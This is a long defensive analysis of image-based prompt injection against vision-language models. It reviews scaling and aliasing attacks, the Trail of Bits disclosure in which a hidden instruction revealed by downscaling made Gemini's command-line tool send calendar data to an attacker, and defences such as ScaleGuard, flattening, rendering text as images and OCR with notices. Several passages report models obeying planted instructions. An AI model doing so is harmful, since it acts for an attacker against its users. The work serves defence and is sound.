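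These failures seem to conflict with the high success rates that Jia and colleagues report because the two studies set very different tasks. Jia's attack counted as successful if another AI model judged that the description shared the target picture's main subject, so many different sentences would pass, whereas a tool call must be exactly right. If a perturbation gave each of 30 tokens a 95% chance of being correct, the complete command would appear in 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of trials. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation: a classifier chooses from a short list of labels, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

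Transfer is improving quickly, at least for the easier task. In Jia's main comparison, two earlier attacks succeeded in less than 1% of trials on commercial models, while the new attack's success rate averaged 75%. In August 2026, the new attack averaged 67% on five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. An attack of this kind could already get a forbidden picture past an AI moderator without any hidden instruction. The experiment did not test the more precise task of changing the amount a model reads on an invoice.

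The perturbations in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acted more like a real instruction. They made models carry out a different task from the one the user had typed, while the images still looked almost unchanged. The attack worked in 66% of trials on models whose internals the attacker could not see, compared with an average of about 17% for four earlier methods. However, the attacker knew the user's request, which makes the attack easier.

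For a company whose assistant runs on a closed model, written text is currently a greater danger than adversarial perturbations, since it works far more often and requires no knowledge of gradients. Perturbations are a greater threat to an open model, because the attacker can download the same weights and compute the perturbation directly. If the sanitiser is also public, as Belkind's pipeline is, the attacker can check in advance which perturbations survive it.

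## Can resizing reveal an instruction that was not visible before?

Shrinking a picture can reveal an instruction that was unreadable at full size, whereas most other image processing can only weaken what an attacker has put there. The program that shrinks the picture may either keep only pixels that the attacker chose or average away the detail that was hiding the words.

### Aliasing

Take a picture made of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black and white. A program can halve its width by keeping every second pixel or by averaging the pixels in pairs. The results have little in common:

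| Method | Pixel values in one row |
|---|---|
| Original stripes | 0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255 |
| Keep every second pixel, starting with the first | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep every second pixel, starting with the second | 255, 255, 255, 255 |
| Average each pair | 128, 128, 128, 128 |

Keeping every second pixel gives solid black or solid white, depending on where the program starts. Averaging gives grey, which is also what a person would see from across a room. Keeping every third pixel gives stripes again, but each stripe represents three pixels of the original.

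These false patterns are examples of aliasing. A program can capture a repeating pattern reliably only if it takes at least two samples per repetition. The stripes repeat every two pixels, so keeping every second pixel takes only one sample per repetition, and the result looks the same as a plain surface.

In an ordinary photograph, aliasing causes jagged edges, or ripples on finely striped cloth. An attacker can use the same effect by changing the pixels that the program will keep when it shrinks the image, so that they form a different picture.

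### Why the resizing method matters

For each new pixel, a resizing program places a window on the old picture and computes a weighted average of the pixels inside it. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, showed that the attack depends on how much of the old picture these windows cover. If β is the factor by which each side shrinks and σ is the width of the window in old pixels, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

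r = σ² / β².

When LLaVA 1.5 shrinks the scanned invoice, β is about 4.5. The formula gives these limits for four common methods:

| Method | Window width | Largest share of pixels that can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, which copies one pixel | 1 | 5% |
| Bilinear with a fixed window | 2 | 20% |
| Bicubic with a fixed window | 4 | 78% |
| Area averaging | 4.5 | 100% |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, an attacker can control the entire resized image by controlling one pixel in twenty of the original, while the other nineteen still look like an invoice. With area averaging, every pixel counts equally, so the attacker has to change much of the original visibly.

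The name of a resizing method doesn't show whether it can reveal a hidden instruction, because software libraries implement the same method differently. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for bilinear and bicubic resizing, whereas Pillow widened the window in proportion to the reduction, so that every pixel was used. The same file, shrunk to the same size with bilinear resizing, could therefore show an invoice in one program and something else in another.

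The program ignores more pixels when it shrinks a picture more. The sender has some control over this, because a larger picture must shrink more to fit the same model. Claude's standard tier shrinks each side of the invoice by a factor of only 1.16, and at that ratio even a fixed bilinear window reaches every pixel.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Image-scaling attacks first targeted image classifiers, many of which accept pictures of only one small size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced the attack and used it to make cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent misclassify images, even though these companies kept the details of their resizing secret.

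Quiring and colleagues then tested which resizing methods let an attacker make the small picture pass as the target while the large one still looks innocent. They used 600 photographs, each paired with a target of a different kind, and a classifier that takes 224 × 224 pixel pictures. The small pictures fooled the classifier nearly every time with the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods. The lowest rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method.

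It was harder to make the large pictures look normal. The researchers showed samples to 36 people and asked what they could see. Most people noticed nothing odd in pictures made for OpenCV or TensorFlow to shrink more than fivefold. In pictures made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always saw the target showing through.

Attacks designed for area averaging fared no better. They fooled the classifier every time but badly distorted the large picture, and the highest average PSNR was 8.6 decibels. At that level, pixel values typically change by about 95 steps out of 255, compared with about 6 for Belkind's whole pipeline. Even when the researchers chose photographs that already resembled the target, the target remained visible in every case.

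If a system has to keep a vulnerable resizing method, Quiring and colleagues propose filtering the image first. Their filter finds the pixels that the resizing will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, ignoring neighbours that the resizing will also use. It blocked all the standard attacks and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. To get past it, an attacker who knows about the filter has to change about half the pixels around each pixel the resizing uses, and changing 20% already left clear traces.

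This filter would be hard to use in a CDR system at a mail gateway, because it requires the exact resizing method and final size. The company that runs the model may not publish the method and may change it without notice.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later found that most scaling defences fail against an attacker who exploits weaknesses in the resizing and the model at the same time. Detection looks more promising. The methods in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reliably detected attacks that replace the whole downscaled image, even when the attacker adapted to the detector. They also performed well when only a small part of the image changed, which is closer to adding a single line to an invoice.

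### The 2025 disclosure

Newer models accept pictures of many sizes, which reduces the need to shrink them. But the software around a model may still shrink them, and *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that this was enough to attack deployed products. The hidden picture was now a written instruction, which a VLM might follow.

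The attack worked on Google's Gemini through its command-line tool, web interface and API. It also worked on two other Google products, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI product. Trail of Bits expects many other systems to share the weakness.

In the main demonstration, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool a picture that looked harmless. The shrunken copy contained an instruction, and the model followed it by sending the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The attack also depended on the default Zapier configuration the researchers used, which approved every tool call without asking the user to confirm.

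The command-line tool showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio showed one, but at full size, so even a careful user would have approved a different image from the one the model received.

The disclosure shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates to indicate how reliably it works. Neither it nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark.

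Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads and avoid shrinking pictures. If they have to transform a picture, they should show the user the version that the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. The company's strongest recommendation is that text in a picture should not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it.

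Trail of Bits also advises against relying on whichever resizing method seems least vulnerable. Quiring and colleagues do recommend a particular method, area averaging, but they were considering a different attack. Their earlier tests hid whole photographs, and people looked closely at the results. Hiding a line of text requires changes to a much smaller part of the picture, and users may only glance at the image. Area averaging is still a better choice than nearest neighbour, but the tests on photographs don't establish that it stops hidden text.

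Trail of Bits says phones and other small devices may be more exposed because they more often require a fixed image size and use weaker resizing methods. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the summary of a follow-up talk, extends the concern to other preparatory steps such as dithering, which imitates shades of colour with patterns of dots.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with images that a program adjusted after each of the model's replies. Their success rates are hard to interpret. They report success in 87% and 91% of trials for two versions of the attack, but 84.5% in the paper's summary. They also used only 20 images and did not ask people whether the changes were visible.

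The attack also worked about equally well with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. If it depended on aliasing, the choice of resizing method should have made a clear difference. The images may instead have acted as adversarial perturbations, and the paper reports no test of the full-size images that would rule this out.

### Words that appear when detail disappears

Area averaging protects against aliasing because it uses every pixel, but it can also make a picture readable. A newspaper photograph, for example, is printed as small dots of ink, and a reader sees a face only from far enough away that the eye averages the dots.

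Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, studied hidden instructions that work on a similar principle. They used an image generator to build short instructions into the structure of busy scenes, such as woven fabric or dense foliage. The texture distracts from the letters at full size, but shrinking the image removes much of the texture and leaves the letters.

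Their test set contained 300 pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, made by combining 30 instructions with 10 scenes. The researchers asked four commercial models to describe each picture and report any visible text, first at full size and then after reduction to 64 × 64 pixels. Another model, without access to the picture, compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction. The attack succeeded if the model under test missed the instruction at full size but found it in the small version.

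The average success rate was 58.75%, compared with 41.08% for an existing image generator that can also hide patterns in scenes. The researchers then shrank the same 300 pictures less severely:

| Size after reduction | Reduction of each side | Average success rate | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8-fold | 58.75% | 54.3% to 62.7% |
| 128 pixels | 4-fold | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
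| 224 pixels | 2.3-fold | 6.85% | no model above 10.7% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5-fold | 5.60% | no model above 10.7% |

The effect is strong only when images are shrunk drastically. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test and do not assume that deployed models shrink images this far. Among the open models in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), LLaVA 1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP resize every image to 224 or 336 pixels, sizes at which the attack rarely worked. Others accept much larger images but may still shrink those that exceed their token budget, as *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) notes of Pixtral and the Qwen models.

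The low rates at 224 and 336 pixels don't prove that those sizes are safe. The researchers selected their training pictures for the reduction to 64 pixels, so the test doesn't show how high the rates could be with pictures made for a milder reduction.

An attack counted as successful if the model missed the instruction at full size but reported it after resizing. The model's failure to read the instruction at full size is not evidence that a person would miss it, and the researchers do not claim that people cannot see the words. If the model read the instruction at both sizes, the attack counted as a failure, although such a picture could be just as dangerous in practice. The model only had to report the words; it had no task to abandon and no tools to misuse.

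A separate experiment tested whether AI agents would act on the instructions. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each had to complete a task on a web page that contained one of the pictures, some harmless buttons and ten elements controlled by the attacker. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent stated the hidden instruction or did something the attacker wanted:

| Agent and pictures | Stated the instruction | Acted as the attacker wanted |
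|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | 37.33% | 2.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, attack | 67.67% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o, baseline | 12.67% | 1.67% |
| GPT-4o, attack | 30.33% | 3.67% |

The agents noticed the words far more often than they acted on them. Across 300 pictures, harmful actions increased by five cases for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, too few to say much about the size of the effect. The agents were also told to look for hidden text, which an invoice assistant would have no reason to do. Because the page displayed the pictures at 512 pixels, the experiment is weak evidence about resizing in particular.

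### Comparing several sizes

Zhao and colleagues tested defences on a different set of 100 pictures, using one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a more lenient judge that accepted partial matches. Their success rates therefore can't be compared with those in the main test. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 68% of cases.

| Processing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area averaging | 67% |
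| Median filter | 67% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75, then area averaging | 69% |
| Gaussian blur | 67% |
| Random masking of parts of the picture | 68% |

None of the five, including the median filter, made a measurable difference. A more selective version of that filter defeated the aliasing attacks in the 2020 tests by replacing a few isolated pixels that didn't match their neighbours. But here the words lie in the broad structure of the picture, which filters and compression are designed to preserve.

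The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text that a model finds in the 512-pixel picture and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the picture if text that is absent from the large version keeps appearing in the smaller ones.

ScaleGuard cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack pictures that the researchers had not used to set its thresholds. It rejected 28 of the pictures and let the other 42 through, including 17 that succeeded.

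The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector. They retrained the image generator once, using pictures that had escaped detection, and tested 40 new ones. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence and 15.0% of the time with ScaleGuard. ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of the attack pictures, down from 40% before the retraining, and an attacker could repeat the retraining many times.

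Far fewer attacks succeeded under a stricter judge that required an exact match. Under this judge, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% after adaptation. The second reduction is based on seven successful attacks and could be due to chance. ScaleGuard lowered the rate under both judges, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on what counts as reading the instruction.

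ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test or the 40 in the second. Zero errors in 70 pictures is still consistent with a true error rate of about 4%, which would be a nuisance for a company that receives hundreds of invoices a day. Ordinary documents may cause few false alarms, because ScaleGuard checks for text that appears when a picture shrinks, and small print becomes unreadable instead. However, a model that misreads blurred print could report words that are not there. ScaleGuard also needs ten views of every picture, and the researchers did not measure how much time this adds.

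### Resizing by the sanitiser

Belkind's pipeline shrinks a picture to 97% and enlarges it again. This is too mild to reveal a hidden picture, because every original pixel still contributes to the result. The one-pixel stripes would stay sharp in some places and fade to grey roughly every 32 pixels, where a new pixel falls halfway between a black one and a white one.

This small resize could, however, interfere with an attack designed to work when the model's own software later shrinks the image. Such an attack needs particular pixels to keep their values, but the resize mixes many of them with their neighbours, and the blur that follows mixes them further. The pipeline would probably spoil an attack based on aliasing if the attacker had not planned for it, although Belkind and colleagues did not test this. But Zhao's pictures were just as effective after blur and ordinary JPEG compression.

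The pipeline's limit of 30 million pixels does little to prevent large reductions. Claude's standard tier would shrink a square image of that size to about a fifth of its width and height. A limit close to the model's input size would follow Trail of Bits' advice much more closely.

A sanitiser could also do the large reduction itself, so that the model's software has nothing left to shrink. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends resizing images before upload to keep coordinates accurate, and states that the result is then identical to what Claude sees. For the standard tier, the sanitiser would reduce the invoice to 924 × 1,307 pixels, and Claude would add only the blank margin at the bottom.

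If the company shows a reviewer the same reduced file that the model receives, any instruction that emerges during the reduction is in the picture the reviewer sees. This prevents the attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, which relied on the model receiving a different picture from the one a person saw. The sanitiser should use area averaging, which prevents the attacker from controlling the result through a few pixels. The review has to come after the reduction because the instruction may not be visible in the original.

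Shrinking the image doesn't remove the instruction, though, and may create the readable version, which the sanitiser then saves in a clean file. Claude's high-resolution tier would have accepted the original invoice without shrinking it, so a sanitiser that reduced the page unnecessarily could give the model words it would not otherwise have received.

The match also holds for only one model. If the company switched to GPT-4o, the service would shrink the sanitised page again, to 768 × 1,086 pixels. An agent with image-editing tools might make its own smaller copies. A mail program may also shrink the page to fit a preview window, so the human reviewer needs to open it at its actual size.

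A person and a model may notice different things in the same pixels. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually followed even nearly invisible text, and a reviewer could similarly miss an instruction that appears only faintly when an image is shrunk. If nobody reviews the invoices, the main benefit of a shared picture is that any automatic check examines the pixels the model will receive.

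## Does turning a document into page images weaken the instructions in it?

Turning a document into page images often weakens the instructions in it. This process, called flattening, converts each page to a picture and builds a new file from the pictures. It removes scripts, macros and invisible text but keeps the visible words as pixels. Most models follow an instruction less readily as pixels than as typed text, but the protection ranges from complete to almost none.

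### How Dangerzone flattens a document

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone* is a free program for people who have to open files from strangers, such as journalists. It accepts more than 20 file types. Micah Lee, who developed it, compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in, in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*. If the supplier sent the invoice as a Word file, Dangerzone would handle it like this:

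1. It opens the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, and converts it to a PDF.
2. Still in the sandbox, it turns each page into raw pixel data, a long list of red, green and blue values.
3. Outside the sandbox, it builds a new PDF from those values and nothing else.
4. If the user wants, it runs OCR on the new pages and adds the recognised words as a text layer.

Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024) explain in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* that Dangerzone is designed on the assumption that a determined attacker will find a flaw in the program that opens the file and take control of that program. Since version 0.7.0, Dangerzone's sandbox has therefore used gVisor, a Google project that sits between the program and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who controls the program has to break out of gVisor before reaching the kernel.

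Dangerzone's OCR step makes the new PDF searchable, as The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) notes, but it also turns every visible instruction back into machine-readable text. The step is still part of the tool, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.11.0 released* (2026) reports that a new version runs it up to six times faster.

### Does the model get text or a picture?

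Flattening can change how a model treats visible words only if the model receives them as an image, which depends on the file type and the service. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, GPT models receive both page images and extracted text from a PDF, as Claude does, but only the text from Word and PowerPoint files. A Word invoice sent directly to a GPT model arrives as text. If the invoice is first flattened without OCR, it arrives as page images with no text to extract.

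The extracted text may also differ from the page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make a PDF display one thing while text extraction returns another. Several need no hidden text. For example, a PDF can store replacement wording for visible words as an accessibility feature, and some extraction programs return the replacement. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods. Their test files contained false claims and altered answers rather than commands, but an attacker could deliver a command the same way.

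A service that reads only rendered pages should avoid this problem, but users can't count on a service to read files that way every time. None of the 25 tricks worked on Gemini's web chat in short documents or in documents of 40 and 80 pages. In a 120-page document, 21 worked, apparently because the service had switched to text extraction. Flattening the file before upload, without OCR, leaves no text layer to extract.

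### Rendering text before the model reads it

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes Pictionary, a defence against prompt injection based on this change of form. Software renders all untrusted text, such as documents and tool results, as black-on-white images for the model, without filtering or rewording it. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain typed text.

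The researchers first checked whether models prefer typed instructions. They gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as "answer in French" and "answer in German", with one typed and the other in a picture. When the models received only one instruction, they nearly always followed it, whether it was typed or pictured. When two conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed one about twice as often as the pictured one. For Kimi-K2.6, the ratio was about 300 to 1.

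The main experiment covered ten models and two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it, but the document contains a planted instruction to make an unrelated tool call, such as a money transfer. The benchmark combines four documents with 14 attack goals, and any call to the attacker's chosen tool counts as a success. AgentDojo tests agents on multi-step banking, office, travel and messaging tasks. The researchers used 130 combinations of task and attack goal, and an attack succeeded only if the agent completed the attacker's goal exactly. They tried seven fixed attack texts on each combination. The table gives the share of combinations in which at least one worked.

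| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
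| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

Rendering never made a model more vulnerable in this test. It stopped every DirectInject attack on GPT-5.4 mini, although three quarters of them had succeeded as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro still made the attacker's tool call in more than half of the combinations, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' experiments, where it readily followed instructions in images.

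Misread account numbers explain little of the improvement on AgentDojo. When the researchers also counted attack attempts with wrong or incomplete details, the success rates for page images rose by at most 6.2 percentage points.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Fixed attack texts are an easy test, so Zhang and colleagues also used three kinds of adaptive attack. In the first, a program learned short additions to an attack text by trial and error. In the second, an AI agent wrote, tested and improved whole attack texts. In the third, seven human experts who could see the models' replies and tool calls spent a total of 144 hours attacking them, at a cost of about $20,000.

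The researchers pooled every attack that these methods produced and tried all of them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A combination of task and goal counted as broken if any attack in the pool succeeded:

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
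| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Rendering documents as page images greatly reduced successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 but barely reduced them on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The differences for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are too small to show any benefit. According to the paper, all six models faced the same 45 combinations, but the percentages for the Claude and GPT models are possible only with 42, the number the human experts attempted. If the total was 42, rendering prevented one of six successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and one of eight on GPT-5.5.

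These two models already resisted most typed attacks, so rendering the text as images had fewer attacks left to prevent. A company that uses one of them shouldn't expect much extra protection against a persistent attacker. The benefit can be large for a cheaper model facing routine attacks.

### What it costs

Turning documents into page images hardly affected reading comprehension on DirectInject, where the share of user tasks completed correctly under attack fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. On AgentDojo, the change ranged from a loss of 14.4 points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 9.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One likely reason for the gain is that some typed attacks disrupt the format of the model's answer even when they fail.

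Coding was harder. The researchers gave three models 100 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults reported in public projects, and turned every tool result into page images. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with either text or images. With images, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, the model has to quote the existing line exactly, so one missing underscore makes the edit fail. With images, 37.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's edit commands failed because the quoted line didn't match the file, up from 0.8% with text. Its final score fell much less because it could often try again.

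The same weakness means that flattening an invoice that arrives as typed text may introduce payment errors that the original file would not have caused. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly transcribed 99.4% of all words in page images from AgentDojo, but only 92.7% of words that contained a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. Many of the errors were in long runs of digits, where models dropped a zero or repeated part of the sequence. Bank account numbers are often long runs of digits too.

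Long documents also need several images. In a test with long tool results, putting all the text in one image cut Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's task success from 83% to 20%, and splitting it into pages raised success to 70%. Short texts use more tokens as images than as text. In the coding and customer-service tests, rendering raised the cost per task by 26% to 55%.

### Why models obey typed text more readily

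Like Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training. Developers mostly use typed examples to teach a model to follow instructions, and mostly use pictures to teach it to describe them or answer questions about them.

If this is right, the gap should widen when a model learns to follow instructions. The researchers compared four open models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% with text but only from 0% to 4.8% with images. But InternVL3.5-38B had a large gap even before this training, with 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images. Instruction training therefore seems to widen the gap but can't fully explain it.

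In a further experiment, the researchers tried to remove the gap by training three open models to follow 12,379 harmless instructions drawn as pictures. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of image-borne attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three models. This supports the hypothesis, but the researchers didn't train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase could come from the models becoming more obedient in general.

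The protection may therefore shrink as models change. Developers increasingly train models to operate computers from screenshots, which could also teach them to follow instructions in images. An operator who relies on flattening would have to test it again with every new model.

Turning text into speech also weakened the instructions in it. When the researchers used a speech program to read untrusted text aloud and gave two models the recording, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on one and from 50.5% to 15.8% on the other.

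### Which commands survive rendering?

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of planted command in 191 documents, each with a question for the model to answer. The commands were to add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The wording was identical in the text and image versions. The table shows how often each model carried out the command, first as text and then as an image.

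| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0.00% | 72.12% → 0.00% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0.00% | 5.11% → 0.00% | 0.93% → 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0.00% |
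| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0.00% |

Rendering lowered every rate, but Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer in 77.96% of image cases. An average would hide this weakness, and the model looks well protected when judged by added markers alone. Gemini had the opposite pattern. For the invoice assistant, replacing the answer is the worst of the three outcomes, because the answer is the amount that goes into the accounts.

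On Qwen, planted commands also worked more often when the page image was easier to read. Enlarging the type by 60% raised the rate of answer replacement by more than 25 percentage points, and so did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Coarser pages gave more protection but worse answers. In documents without a planted command, Qwen's F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was 42.2 at the coarsest setting and 48.7 at the default. A flattening tool that produces crisp pages for human readers therefore provides less protection.

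Attackers can also try more than once, as a supplier who sends an invoice every month could. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test that allowed up to eight different commands per document, using a layout and wording that made commands in images more effective. After one attempt, Qwen was 37 percentage points less likely to add the marker correctly when the command came as an image than when it came as text. After eight attempts, the gap was 3 points, and commands to change the format succeeded 100% of the time in both forms. Gemini's gaps for these two kinds of command also largely closed, but GPT-5-nano's remained.

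Rendering the document as images reduced accuracy only slightly on the original questions, where all six models kept between 93% and 102% of their text score. The researchers then added questions that required two pieces of evidence from the document. Qwen's score fell from 59.2 with text to 36.7 with images, and GPT-5-nano kept 89% of its text score. The other four models lost little or nothing.

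*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) suggests a reason for such losses. It found that models are far less likely to reason step by step when given text as an image, and that this accounts for most of the drop in performance. The drop was much smaller for real document pages than for text that researchers had rendered as images for the test, so both rendering studies may overstate the loss for ordinary scans.

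### Commands that models read but do not follow

To find out whether rendering works only by making text hard to read, Liu and colleagues asked three models to copy out the planted command from the page image, and separately measured how often the models carried it out:

| Model and command | Copied out correctly | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, add a marker | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, change the format | 72% | 2% |
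| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace the answer | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-5-nano, add a marker | 52% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, change the format | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace the answer | 37% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, add a marker | 91% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, change the format | 98% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace the answer | 96% | 0% |

Gemini could read nearly every command in the page images but ignored many of them. When the user gave permission to carry out commands in the document, Gemini did so every time, from the same images. Converting the document to images left the instructions intact, and whether Gemini followed them depended on the user's prompt.

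Converting the page images back to text with OCR can remove much of the protection. In one experiment, Qwen carried out 1.11% of the marker and format commands when given page images and 41.80% when given OCR transcripts of the same pages, despite the recognition errors in the transcripts. It carried out 70.96% when given the original typed text.

The researchers also examined where Qwen stores a command internally. When the command was typed, blocking the model's access to the command's tokens completely stopped the model from following it. When the command was in an image, the same step only reduced how often the model changed the format from 79% to 76% of cases. Only blocking the whole page stopped the model from following the command. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so tokens elsewhere on the page also carry the command. Masking only the tokens that cover a written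 instruction may therefore be too late to stop the model from following it.

### Instructions that were already in a picture

Flattening a document makes a model less likely to obey typed instructions because it turns the words into a picture. An instruction in a scan, photograph or screenshot is already part of a picture, so flattening does not have this effect on it. Zhang and colleagues state that their defence does not protect against image-based attacks, and give scanned PDFs as an example.

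Adding OCR can even make matters worse for a scan. The table shows how an instruction in a PDF would reach a Claude or GPT model, assuming that the service extracts only the text stored in the file:

| Original form | Not flattened | Flattened without OCR | Flattened with OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible typed words | Text and picture | Picture | Text and picture |
| Invisible text | Text | Removed | Removed |
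| Words in a scan or photograph | Picture | Picture | Text and picture |

The supplier's scanned invoice belongs in the last row. If the scan had no text layer, flattening it without OCR does not weaken a written instruction. Flattening it with OCR gives the model a typed copy of the instruction, and Qwen obeyed typed instructions far more often. Nobody has measured how models respond when a flattened scan gives them both forms, but an operator can avoid the risk by switching OCR off for the model's copy. People who need to search the invoices can have a separate copy with the text layer.

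## Which protections work on what the picture says?

A file sanitiser can't judge what the words in a picture mean, or whether the person who wrote them has the right to give the assistant orders. Both judgements are difficult because legitimate pictures also contain requests. An invoice asks the company to pay a certain account by a certain date, so a filter that rejected every picture containing a request would reject most of the company's invoices. The supplier has the right to ask for payment, but not to tell the assistant to forward the company's emails.

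### Reading the text first

In an OCR defence, one program extracts the text from a picture and passes it to the model, either without the suspicious parts or with a label warning about them. Chen and colleagues tried three versions in their tool-call test, using a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the text. The main model received both this text and the picture, which still contained the attacker's line.

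In the first version, GPT-5 mini left out anything that it identified as an injection. The second version added a warning not to follow any instruction that appeared only in the picture. In the third, GPT-5 mini left nothing out, but a notice before and after the text told the main model that this was untrusted data. The researchers also tested two system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) without any OCR. The table gives the attack success rates, each based on 100 trials:

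| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Filtered OCR text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR text with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered OCR text marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| System prompt: treat the image as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| System prompt: call tools only if the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |

Filtering alone was the weakest OCR defence. It cleaned the extracted text, but the picture still contained the attacker's line, and the model had no warning to distrust it. Adding the warning helped greatly on Claude and Gemini. Unfiltered text did best on GPT-5.5 and Gemini, perhaps because the attacker's line then appeared in a passage marked as untrusted.

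These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that Qwen obeyed OCR transcripts far more often than page images. But Liu and colleagues replaced the picture with the transcript, while Chen and colleagues kept the picture and put a notice around the transcript. Chen and colleagues didn't test unfiltered text without the notice, so the notice may account for most of the benefit. An operator who adds OCR should add the notice too.

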